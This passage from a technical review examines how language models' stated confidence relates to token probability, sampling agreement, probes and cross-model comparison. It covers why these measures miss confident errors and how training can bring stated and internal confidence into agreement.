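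The ceiling could be very low for stated confidence. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for it as a number and as a verbal label, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.126. If the two formats measure the same quantity equally well, with unrelated errors (what psychologists call parallel forms), that correlation is the reliability of each. Stated confidence in either format could then correlate with a perfectly reliable measure at no more than √0.126, or 0.35. If the probe's reliability were 0.9, the ceiling would be √(0.126 × 0.9), or 0.34, and the observed correlation of 0.086 between stated confidence and the probe would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.26.

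However, the data contradict the assumption. If Ghosh and colleagues' three formats (a number, a label and the choice to answer or pass) were parallel forms, their correlations would be equal apart from sampling error, but they ranged from −0.069 to 0.247. The data also contradict the looser assumption that the formats reflect one quantity with different amounts of noise, because the product of the three correlations is negative, which that assumption rules out. The formats must therefore differ in what they measure or share some errors. For instance, the choice to answer may depend on how a model responds to a penalty as well as on its confidence.

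Repeating the same prompt gives a much higher estimate of reliability. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked GLM-5, a large Chinese model, for its confidence on 598 MMLU questions and asked again three months later. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.71, which would put the ceiling at 0.84. The estimates may differ partly because GLM-5 is very different from a small Qwen2.5 model, but they also count different things as noise. Noise could explain much of the weak agreement with token probability if the aim is to measure a model's confidence however the question is put, because the effect of the format then counts as noise. It explains little of the weak agreement if the aim is only to measure the score that one fixed prompt produces.

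Changing both the format and the task can remove agreement altogether. For 20 models in the *Atlas*, Cacioli measured how well two signals ranked right answers above wrong ones: stated confidence on MMLU, and choices to keep, withdraw or bet on answers to other questions. The two AUROCs had a correlation of 0.00. The *Atlas* also corrects the previous section's claim that DeepSeek-R1's choices favored wrong answers over right ones, which came from a scoring error. The model withdrew 95% of its right answers, but it made only six errors, too few to show how it treats wrong ones.

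Noise can also create a trend. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared two black-box measures, stated confidence and sampling agreement, in gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. On 17 sets of questions, the two measures ranked questions more similarly as the number of samples grew. Del and colleagues interpret this as the measures converging on a shared notion of uncertainty.

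A simpler explanation is that both measures became more reliable, since the researchers also averaged stated confidence over the samples. If both reliabilities rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the observed correlation would rise by 60% even if the true correlation stayed the same. Agreement was also consistently lower in mathematics than in other subjects, which the number of samples can't explain.

### Agreement by pair of measures

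The figures in the table below come from different models, tasks and prompts, so small differences between rows mean little. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the choice of procedure can change whether stated confidence or token probability looks better, even for the same answers. Agreement is reported as a correlation unless otherwise noted.

| Measures compared | Observed agreement | Models and tasks | What raises or lowers it |
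|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence and token probability | 0.135 on average within settings | Zhang and colleagues: 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, eight classification tasks | Higher in larger base models and with more varied stated scores; lower after praise, criticism or irrelevant remarks |
| Stated confidence and token probability | 0.32 to 0.43 | Abstention study: Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, four-option factual questions | Model size, verbal labels or the separate prompt may raise it |
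| Stated confidence and token probability | 6% of variance explained in the median model, or about 0.24 | Cacioli: seven models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, TriviaQA | Saturation of stated confidence lowers it |
| Stated confidence and token probability, word by word or token by token | −0.07 to 0.16 | Marashian and colleagues: Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B, translation | Higher with a number for each whole word; competing synonyms probably lower it |
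| Stated confidence and full semantic entropy (reversed) | −0.03 to 0.59 on TriviaQA, −0.15 to 0.25 on CoQA | Zhang and colleagues: ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models | Usually higher in instruction-tuned models and on self-contained factual questions |
| Stated confidence and hidden-state probe | 0.086 raw, 0.83 after calibration within each set | Ghosh and colleagues: Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, factual recall and mathematics | Pooling sets of different difficulty after calibration inflates it |
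| Discrete semantic entropy and a probe trained to predict it | AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95 | Kossen and colleagues: Llama 2 7B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, short answers | Training the probe on sampling results raises it |
| Sequence probability, claim-conditioned probability and CoCoA | At least 0.78 | Agnimo and colleagues: Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and 13B, four tasks | Shared use of token probabilities raises it |
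| Eccentricity and measures based on token probability | Weak | Agnimo and colleagues: the same models and tasks | Long answers and varied wording probably lower it |
| Stated confidence and sampling agreement (both black-box) | Positive, and rising with the number of samples | Del and colleagues: three reasoning models, 17 sets of questions | Higher with more samples; lower in mathematics |

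## What agreement tells us about correctness

How often a model repeats an answer across samples and the probability it assigns to that answer both describe the model's distribution of answers, which can be concentrated on a wrong one. A model can therefore repeat a wrong answer in every sample and assign it a high probability. How strongly agreement between the two signals supports trusting an answer depends on how often this happens.

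### Four kinds of wrong answer

Chauhan sorts wrong answers by whether repeated samples agree and whether token-level confidence is high. The scheme is called DECK, after its four cells: drift, entrenched, confabulation and knotted. The table illustrates the cells with a model that always names the wrong birthplace for an imaginary architect born in Lyon.

| Cell | Samples agree | High token-level confidence | Example | What flags the error |
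|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | No | No | Five samples name five cities, each with a low probability | Sampling and token probability |
| Drift | No | Yes | Five full sentences name different cities, each with an average token probability of 0.95 | Sampling |
| Knotted | Yes | No | All five samples name Paris, but each wording has a low probability | Token probability |
| Entrenched | Yes | Yes | All five samples are "Paris", with a probability of 0.98 | Neither |

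A judge (a language model that rates the answer) could catch any of these errors if it had accurate information about where the architect was born. Chauhan considers a judge the only output-based check that can catch entrenched errors, and says it can do so only if it was trained independently of the first model.

Chauhan describes drift as a series of different answers, each given confidently, and a knotted error as the same answer given repeatedly with low confidence. Either pattern can come from how confidence is measured rather than from the model itself. Drift can appear when averaging over tokens hides the one uncertain token, and a knotted error can appear when the model always gives the same answer but its probability is split across different wordings. If each answer had only one wording and were scored by its whole-sequence probability, drift would be very unlikely, because the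 model samples answers according to those probabilities.

### How often both measures miss an error

Chauhan tested Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA, PopQA, HaluEval (which tests for false answers) and SelfAware (questions with no known answer). For each model and dataset, Chauhan compared the best black-box measure with the best white-box measure, ranked by AUROC, and used the answer key to set their thresholds. Only one of the two measures flagged 21% to 42% of the wrong answers. For the rest, either both flagged the answer or both missed it.

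Chauhan's counts for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA are detailed enough to separate these cases. The black-box measure scored how little the sampled replies contradicted each other, and the white-box measure was P(True).

| Verdict | Answers | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both confident | 237 | 202 | 85% |
| Only one confident | 115 | 64 | 56% |
| Neither confident | 148 | 29 | 20% |

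The model got 59% of all 500 questions right. Filtering the answers by either measure alone left a set that was about 80% right, and filtering by both raised this to 85%. If the measures' mistakes had been unrelated, about 18 wrong answers would have passed both filters instead of 35, and 91% of the remaining answers would have been right. Adding the second measure therefore gave only about half the improvement that an independent one would have given.

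### Testing the cells with outside evidence

The two scores define the cells, so any error on which they disagree is drift or knotted by definition. Because this pattern can't confirm the scheme, Chauhan also used judges and external labels.

Sampling never flags an error in the knotted and entrenched cells, so when a judge disagrees with sampling about a wrong answer there, the judge has caught an error that sampling missed. For Llama 3 8B on PopQA, 72% of their disagreements about wrong answers were in these two cells. For GPT-4o on PopQA, 70% were in the confabulation cell, where sampling flags every error, so the judge missed those errors. This result is evidence against adding a judge for those answers, although Chauhan interprets it as support for adding one. Judges were not reliably better overall either. On TriviaQA, the best judge of GPT-4o's answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an AUROC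 of 0.651, compared with 0.675 for GPT-4o's own P(True).

One of the external labels was the popularity of the subjects in PopQA. Chauhan predicted that questions about obscure subjects would lead mostly to confabulation, and confabulation was the largest cell in all three models, with 38% to 50% of answers. But about 30% of GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers to these questions were in the entrenched cell. Chauhan suggests that a model may settle on a common answer such as "politician" and repeat it confidently when a templated PopQA question is about an unknown person's occupation.

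Questions about popular subjects were mostly in the entrenched cell, as predicted. This is weak evidence, because there were only 45 such questions and the shares include correct answers, which also tend to be consistent and confident.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether white-box measures can still detect an error when a model gives the same answer in every sample. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and fifteen further samples all had the same meaning. They then measured how well each method separated right answers from these errors and, separately, from errors that varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models on TriviaQA and SciQ.

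| Measure | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Correctness probe | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |

Semantic entropy was bound to miss the self-consistent errors, because Tan and colleagues selected them for having no variation in meaning across samples. They did not select for high token probability, so it is more informative that token probability also dropped to near chance at detecting these errors. For these models, once the samples agree, a high token probability adds little assurance that the answer is correct. A trained probe still adds some, although it too does worse on these errors than on others.

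A misconception in the training data would explain why the measures fail together. If much of the text a language model learns to predict repeats the myth that people taste sweetness only with the tip of the tongue, the model will learn to give that answer a high probability. Its samples will then repeat the myth, and P(True) may also be high because the same training shaped the model's judgement of the answer. All three measures would agree because of the same training data, so their agreement would add no new evidence that the answer is correct. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions and biases from fine-tuning as possible causes of self-consistent errors, but did not test either.

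Self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is sampled, may matter more in larger models. In Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models of 1 to 70 billion, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as size increased. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

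### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, mostly of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Simhi and colleagues continued the work in *HACK* with more natural prompts. Both studies used TriviaQA and Natural Questions and had four steps:

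1. Ask each question six times after three worked examples, once taking the likeliest tokens and five times sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The model counts as knowing the answer if all six replies match the answer key.
2. Ask the known questions again with a different introduction. The first study used a child's request for help with a school project, and a story about two students that included deliberate typing errors. The realistic prompts in *HACK* included ordinary requests for help and instructions to be accurate.
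3. For each wrong answer, measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy.
4. Classify the error as certain if its score passes a threshold. The threshold minimizes the number of certain wrong answers plus uncertain right ones, in a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

The full data had fewer wrong answers than right ones, so sampling both equally made the threshold stricter, and fewer errors counted as certain.

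In one example from *HACK*, Llama 3.1 8B consistently gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. When prompted to be truthful and accurate, it answered "Arctic fox".

The first study classified 10% to 40% of the errors on known questions as certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure. With the realistic prompts in *HACK*, the range was 9% to 43%. These percentages cover only errors on known questions, not all errors or all answers. The base models got only about 4% to 11% of known questions wrong with the realistic prompts, so errors classified as certain affected at most about 5% of the questions they knew.

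The steering check partly supports the distinction between known and unknown questions. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, compared with 5% to 7% on unknown ones. It left most errors on known questions uncorrected, so it does not confirm that the model knew the answer in each case.

The studies also don't show how often black-box and white-box measures both assigned high confidence to the same error. All three certainty measures used token probabilities, and the ranges above apply to each measure separately.

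Since the model answers these questions correctly with another prompt, rephrasing the question might expose an error that repeated sampling would miss. It wouldn't expose every such error, because some persist across prompts. On Natural Questions, *HACK* found that the high-certainty errors under two different prompts overlapped by 13% to 41% on average, compared with 4% to 14% for randomly chosen sets of errors. Rephrasing would probably be even less useful against a misconception, which the model may repeat however the question is worded.

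### Questions that have no answer

The right response to a SelfAware question is to admit that one can't answer it, but Chauhan's three models did this on only 7% to 12% of the questions. The grading was based on phrases such as "I don't know" and "no definitive answer", so a thoughtful reply without one would count as wrong.

No output-based measure reliably separated the admissions from the invented answers. The highest AUROC was 0.59 for Llama 3 8B and 0.53 for the other two models. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 measures scored below 0.5. P(True) was lowest at 0.33, so it usually ranked an invented answer above an admission of ignorance, perhaps partly because "I don't know" is an odd thing to rate as true or false.

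Chauhan attributes the failure to confident answers that the models repeat, and 62% of Llama's replies did fall in the entrenched cell. The shares for GPT-4o and Gemini were higher, at about 71%, but the black-box measure chosen for them gave every reply the same score, so token probability alone determined which cell each reply fell in.

Chauhan also trained probes on Llama's hidden states at four of its 32 layers to predict whether its TriviaQA answers were correct. On new TriviaQA questions, the probes had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.74. On SelfAware, the AUROC was 0.63 at layer 8, 0.47 at layer 16, 0.61 at layer 24 and 0.43 at the last layer. After a correction for testing four layers, only layer 8 was still above chance, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.73.

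This is a weak signal based on 36 replies that admitted ignorance. The best sampling measure scored 0.59, within the margin of error of the probe's 0.63, so the test doesn't establish that the activations held more information than the text. Chauhan recommends refusing such questions or running a document search before computing any confidence score.

### Asking other models

Comparing a model's answer with those of other models could reveal an error that all its own measures miss. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Their method needs only text. A separate model scores the similarity in meaning between replies, and the uncertainty of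 a given model's answer has two parts:

- own variation = 1 − average similarity among the model's own replies
- disagreement = average similarity among its own replies − average similarity between its replies and those of all five models

The sum is 1 minus the average similarity to all five models' replies. Suppose a model always answers "Arctic fox" while the other four always answer "polar bear", and the two answers have a similarity of 0.4. The model's own variation is 0. Its average similarity to all five models is (1 + 4 × 0.4)/5 = 0.52, so the disagreement and the sum are both 0.48. If all five answered "Arctic fox", the sum would be 0.

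Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten replies from one model with two from each of the five models, so both methods used ten replies. The table shows AUROCs for detecting wrong answers on six of the ten tasks, averaged over the five models.

| Questions | Own variation only | With disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.582 | 0.733 |
| CoQA | 0.659 | 0.800 |
| Natural Questions | 0.676 | 0.727 |
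| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.817 |
| GSM8K | 0.617 | 0.651 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.533 | 0.557 |

The figures for CoQA are uncertain because each model made only a few errors on its 100 questions. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, one reply from each of the five models gave higher AUROCs (0.84 to 0.93) than twenty replies from a single model (0.71 to 0.84), so the improvement did not come only from having more samples. Adding disagreement also raised the AUROC for larger closed models on SimpleQA's factual questions, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

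The smallest gain in the table is on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. One would expect this if the models had learned the same misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues instead attribute the result to the many valid ways of answering these questions, which would make models disagree even when they are right.

Comparison with other models can also make detection worse. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding disagreement lowered the AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626 on GSM8K and from 0.808 to 0.713 on Natural Questions. Llama was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, so some of the disagreement there probably came from the other models' mistakes.

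A second model can help without answering the question itself. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable another model finds the first model's answer. This requires only text from the model under test and token probabilities from the other, so it can be used on a closed model. Tan and colleagues gave the answer to a second model and trained a probe on that model's activations. Combining this probe with the original one raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

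Part of that gain probably came from the second model's greater knowledge. When Tan and colleagues used Qwen2.5 72B to check answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the best combination used none of the smaller model's activations.

### When models share mistakes

Hamidieh and colleagues warn that their method will underestimate uncertainty if the models have similar training data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often different models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

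Shared errors also weaken the case for using models as judges. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Other results suggest much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. In *HACK*, pairs of models shared only 9% to 16% of their errors on questions whose answers both knew. These figures are compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, which cover only cases where both models were wrong. A stronger model will often answer correctly where a weaker one errs, and two models that know an answer will seldom both get the question wrong. Comparing models should therefore be good at detecting errors they make despite knowing the answer, but poor at detecting misconceptions they share.

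Models from different companies can still make correlated errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models on ten benchmarks. They scored how often two models gave the same wrong answer beyond chance, adjusting for wrong answers that most models tend to choose, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. To estimate how similarly two models construct text, they compressed the models' replies to unrelated open-ended prompts together. The average shared-error score was 0.167 for the pairs most similar on this measure and 0.086 for the least similar. The score barely changed with how similar the replies were in meaning (0.141 and 0.139).

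Models that agree strongly can still share a bias. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models but only 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and the human consensus. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 shared confident wrong answers with two Claude models more often than expected by chance, though on only 46 questions.

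Agreement between models can be better evidence that an answer is right than a single model's agreement with itself. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement between models to choose among candidate solutions to reasoning problems. This worked better than self-agreement, but errors that the models shared limited the improvement. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) recommends treating disagreement as a strong reason to check an answer, and agreement as only weak evidence that it is right.

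When models agree on a wrong answer, the answer key is sometimes at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven of these questions, at least 36 models chose the same option, which the key marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was mistaken or the question had more than one right answer, so some answers that benchmarks count as confident errors are not errors.

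## Whether training can bring stated and internal confidence together

If the gap between a model's stated confidence and its internal signals is a fault in reporting, as Miao and Ungar believe, changing how the model reports its confidence should close it. If Kumaran and colleagues are right that stated confidence reflects a separate evaluation, forcing it to match token probability could destroy information, because stated confidence helps predict when a model will abstain or notice an error. Several groups have closed much of the gap by making stated confidence match a probe, the graded results of repeated sampling, or the answer key. The choice of target affects whether the resulting agreement is evidence of anything.

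### Steering stated confidence towards a probe

Miao and Ungar leave the model's weights alone and steer its activations while it rates its confidence. To find the steering direction, they asked for ratings under 11 instructions that encouraged different levels of confidence, then compared high and low ratings of the same question. The direction therefore can't simply reflect the difference between easy and hard questions. The method has four steps:

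1. Use the accuracy probe to estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly, and recalibrate this estimate on validation questions.
2. Try a range of steering strengths on the validation questions and record the average stated confidence that each produces.
3. For a new question, find the strength that on average produces the probe's estimate, and apply it while the model rates its confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, for example, a strength of −0.5 gave an average of 29%.
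4. Average 50 such ratings. The model solves the problem in separate runs without steering.

The table shows the results on MATH. The squared error compares stated confidence with the share of 50 solutions that were right.

| Model | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, steered | Squared error, before | Squared error, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.024 |
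| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.035 |

Miao and Ungar describe the improvement in calibration as four- to sevenfold, but these figures give 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4.

Without a reported AUROC, it is unclear how much steering improved discrimination. For Qwen2.5 7B, it may not have improved at all. Before steering, the model's squared error was 0.167, of which miscalibration contributed at least 0.130, the square of the calibration error. Ideal relabelling of the unsteered ratings would therefore have reduced the squared error to 0.037 or less, which is about what steering achieved.

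The steering direction transfers across datasets better in some models than in others. Using a direction found on MATH, Miao and Ungar shifted Llama's average confidence on MMLU from 4% to 76%, but Qwen's only from 58% to 69%. Directions from base models also worked in their instruction-tuned versions. But making the ratings accurate is harder than shifting them, because it requires a probe that works on the new questions. Miao and Ungar report the full method's calibration only on MATH.

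*Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) changes the weights instead, training a model to prefer replies whose stated confidence matches its token probability. Accuracy stayed stable in Gemma 2 9B, fell in Mistral 7B and rose in Llama 3.2 3B. The method helps most when token probability is better calibrated than stated confidence. In Miao and Ungar's tests on MATH, token probability was much worse calibrated, so matching it would have worsened the calibration of stated confidence.

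### Training on graded samples

A model might learn to state in a single reply the confidence that repeated sampling would reveal. Cacioli (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. The model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each, and the number of correct answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Despite the paper's title, the target measures accuracy rather than agreement among the samples. If the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, its agreement is perfect but its target is 5%.

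The pre-registered version used only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. Nearly all of these questions had high confidence targets, so the model learned to give high confidence to everything. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. This counted as a failure under the rules Cacioli had set in advance.

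After seeing the first result, Cacioli switched to training on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of the first token and 0.805 for a last-layer probe, both measured before training. A control model, trained with the targets shuffled among the questions, scored 0.501, so practice with the format can't explain the gain.

The trained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. Cacioli doesn't report a calibration error, but these figures imply one of about 0.18. Before training, the error must have been around 0.4, since the model rated nearly every answer near the top of the scale and got 57% right. Accuracy again fell by more than seven points, so training changed the model's answers as well as its confidence.

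Transfer to MMLU was weaker, with the AUROC rising from 0.535 to 0.616. The second figure is uncertain because accuracy apparently jumped from 54% to 77%, which is implausible after training on 2,000 trivia questions, and the trained model's new answer format required a different parser. Cacioli probed the activations only before training, so the study doesn't show whether training changed them.

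### Learning from confidence after the answer

A model can often judge its answer better after writing it than before. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving mathematics problems. The average AUROC rose from 0.61 before solving to 0.77 after.

Kale then tried to predict this later confidence in advance, using five open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Kale trained a probe to predict correctness from activations recorded after the answer, then fitted a regression to predict that probe's output from activations recorded before the answer. The table compares the regression's AUROC with those of probes trained directly on correctness.

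| Questions | Correctness probe, before answer | Regression, before answer | Correctness probe, after answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

On factual recall, the regression also reduced calibration error from 0.161 to 0.133. It may do better than direct training because a probability is a less noisy target than a right-or-wrong label. It transferred between datasets of the same kind, but poorly between different kinds. Kale also reports an advantage with only 25 training examples, but the after-answer probe that supplied the targets was trained on the full training set, so the regression benefited from many more labels.

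This method brings two internal measures closer together but leaves the model's weights and stated confidence unchanged. One could train stated confidence on the regression's output, but Kale did not try this.

### Training on correctness with a scoring rule

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best average score for stating the true probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built one into reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make highly rewarded replies more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Theirs is

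R = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². An answer with a 0.7 chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 0.7, but only 0.40 if it states 1. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving its likeliest answer. With the squared term alone, it could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence.

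Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the passages needed to answer them, and tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets.

| Training | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
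| With scoring rule | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Adding the scoring rule barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, from 63.0% to 62.1%. Discrimination transferred well to other datasets, but much of the calibration did not. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidences in contradictory answers could also add up to more than 1.

The reward mattered more for calibration than the written analysis of uncertainty that the model produced before its rating. A model trained with this reward but without the analysis had a calibration error of only 0.09 on HotpotQA. Adding an analysis to the model trained with the usual reward reduced its error only to 0.34.

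Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward of 2q − q² for right answers and −q² for wrong ones, where q is the model's stated confidence. This is equivalent to giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracting the squared difference between that score and q, because 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q². In Llama-3-8B, average stated confidence fell from 0.869 to 0.403, while accuracy rose slightly, from 0.345 to 0.358. Overconfidence, the difference between the two, fell from 0.523 to 0.045.

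The calibration errors in this study are harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues report an initial calibration error of 0.383 alongside the overconfidence of 0.523, but calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy on the same answers. In their other comparisons, calibration error fell from 0.357 to 0.036, from 0.408 to 0.119 and from 0.647 to 0.133. Calibration clearly improved, but it is uncertain by how much.

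Discrimination improved too. The correlation between stated confidence and the share of sampled answers that were right rose from 0.18 to 0.52, although Guo and colleagues report no AUROC for stated confidence. Training overcorrected on TriviaQA, where the model got 68% of the questions right but its average confidence was only about 0.48. The same training also produced low calibration error in Qwen2.5 7B, mostly by making it state low confidence. All these tests used factual questions, so they don't show whether the training would transfer to other tasks.

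A calibrated model may still rank its answers poorly. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, applied the reward from Damani and colleagues to Qwen3 8B, then trained a separate model to judge its replies. On HotpotQA, the judge and the stated confidence had similar calibration errors (0.081 and 0.100), but the judge's AUROC was 0.753, compared with 0.596 for stated confidence.

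Damani and colleagues found that stated confidence beat such judges on new tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overtraining the judges. In their own tests, training a judge for longer worsened its Brier score on new tasks from 0.184 to 0.258.

Xu and colleagues take the judge's lead as evidence that internal representations contain more information than words do. But the judge receives only the question and the written reply, so its lead could come from its own training. A probe of the answering model's activations would be a better test.

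### Did the representations change?

The most direct evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who compared the model's activations and token probabilities before and after training. The probabilities changed mainly at the digit of the confidence rating and hardly at all during the reasoning. At that digit, the arrangement of the activations stayed almost the same in every layer, as measured by a similarity score called CKA.

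Guo and colleagues also trained a version of the model to write an uncertainty marker during its reasoning. Its weights changed by a similar amount, but its later layers became noticeably different. Guo and colleagues conclude that training on stated confidence sharpened a signal the model already had, which fits Miao and Ungar's view.

The accuracy signal can still change when the CKA score is high. CKA summarizes the arrangement of all the activations, so a change along a single direction could have little effect on it. A better test would be to fit a correctness probe before training and apply it to the trained model. The signal has probably stayed where it was if the old probe still works, and has moved if only a newly fitted probe does.

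### What agreement is worth after training

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly and states a confidence of 0.4, while a probe scores the answer 0.9 because the topic is usually easy. The disagreement is a reason to check the answer. Steering the model to match the probe would raise its stated confidence to about 0.9 and remove the disagreement. Across many questions, the two measures would then correlate closely, but the correlation would show only that the steering worked. Any fault in the probe would also affect the stated confidence.

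The training target determines how much independence the measures lose. Matching stated confidence to token probability also weakens sampling agreement as a check, because samples and token probabilities come from the same distribution. Training with a scoring rule reduces independence less, because the reward compares stated confidence only with correctness. But a correctness probe trained on the same questions learns from the same labels, so the model and the probe could both learn that questions about minor film actors are hard, and the two measures could agree for that reason alone.

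Xu and colleagues also trained the answering model and the judge in turn. The model received a higher reward when the judge's score matched the truth, and the judge then learned from the model's new replies. On HotpotQA, the judge's AUROC reached 0.800, compared with 0.757 for a judge of a model trained with the usual reward. However, the judge is no longer an independent check on the model's replies, because the model has learned to write replies that this judge can assess.

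This loss may be acceptable to a user who wants only a number that predicts errors. The loss matters more on questions without an answer key, where disagreement between measures may be the only sign of a fault.

### Keeping one measure out of training

To preserve the check, researchers can keep one measure out of training and test agreement on fresh questions:

1. **Choose the held-out measure before training.** It must not influence the reward, the prompt, the steering strength or the decision when to stop. Picking the version of the model that agrees best with the held-out measure would be an indirect way of training on it. Its likely errors should also differ from those of the training target.
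2. **Set aside new topics.** The questions should include many that the model gets wrong. If the held-out measure is a probe, its training questions need the same mix. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe can't learn to recognize uncertainty from questions that the model has memorized or finds too easy.
3. **Train a control model on shuffled targets,** as Cacioli did.
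4. **Measure everything again after training.** The model's answers may have changed, so scores from before training may no longer apply. Compare the measures within each set of questions, to avoid mistaking differences in difficulty between sets for agreement.

If stated confidence agrees better with the held-out measure after training, and the control shows no such gain, the model has learned more than how to imitate its training target. Some of the agreement could still arise because both measures respond to the question's topic. Adding a passage that contains the answer, as Kossen and colleagues did, would help test this.

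In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) found that hedging words such as "perhaps" shift in meaning between tasks, which limits their use as a held-out measure even though they need only text. They used the average sampling-based confidence behind each hedge to predict GPT-5's confidence in new sentences. The predictions were off by 0.11 on average within a task and by 0.26 across tasks.

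Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, come closest to the full design, although they trained an internal score instead of stated confidence. They fine-tuned ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the right option. They then compared this score with how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a single option, whether or not that option was right, which they had not used in training.

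On new topics in science and medicine, the score followed concentration more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5 9B on medical questions, its correlation was 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, its correlation was 0.84 with concentration and 0.99 with accuracy. Scores trained on arithmetic also followed concentration when Yax and colleagues tested them on science and medicine.

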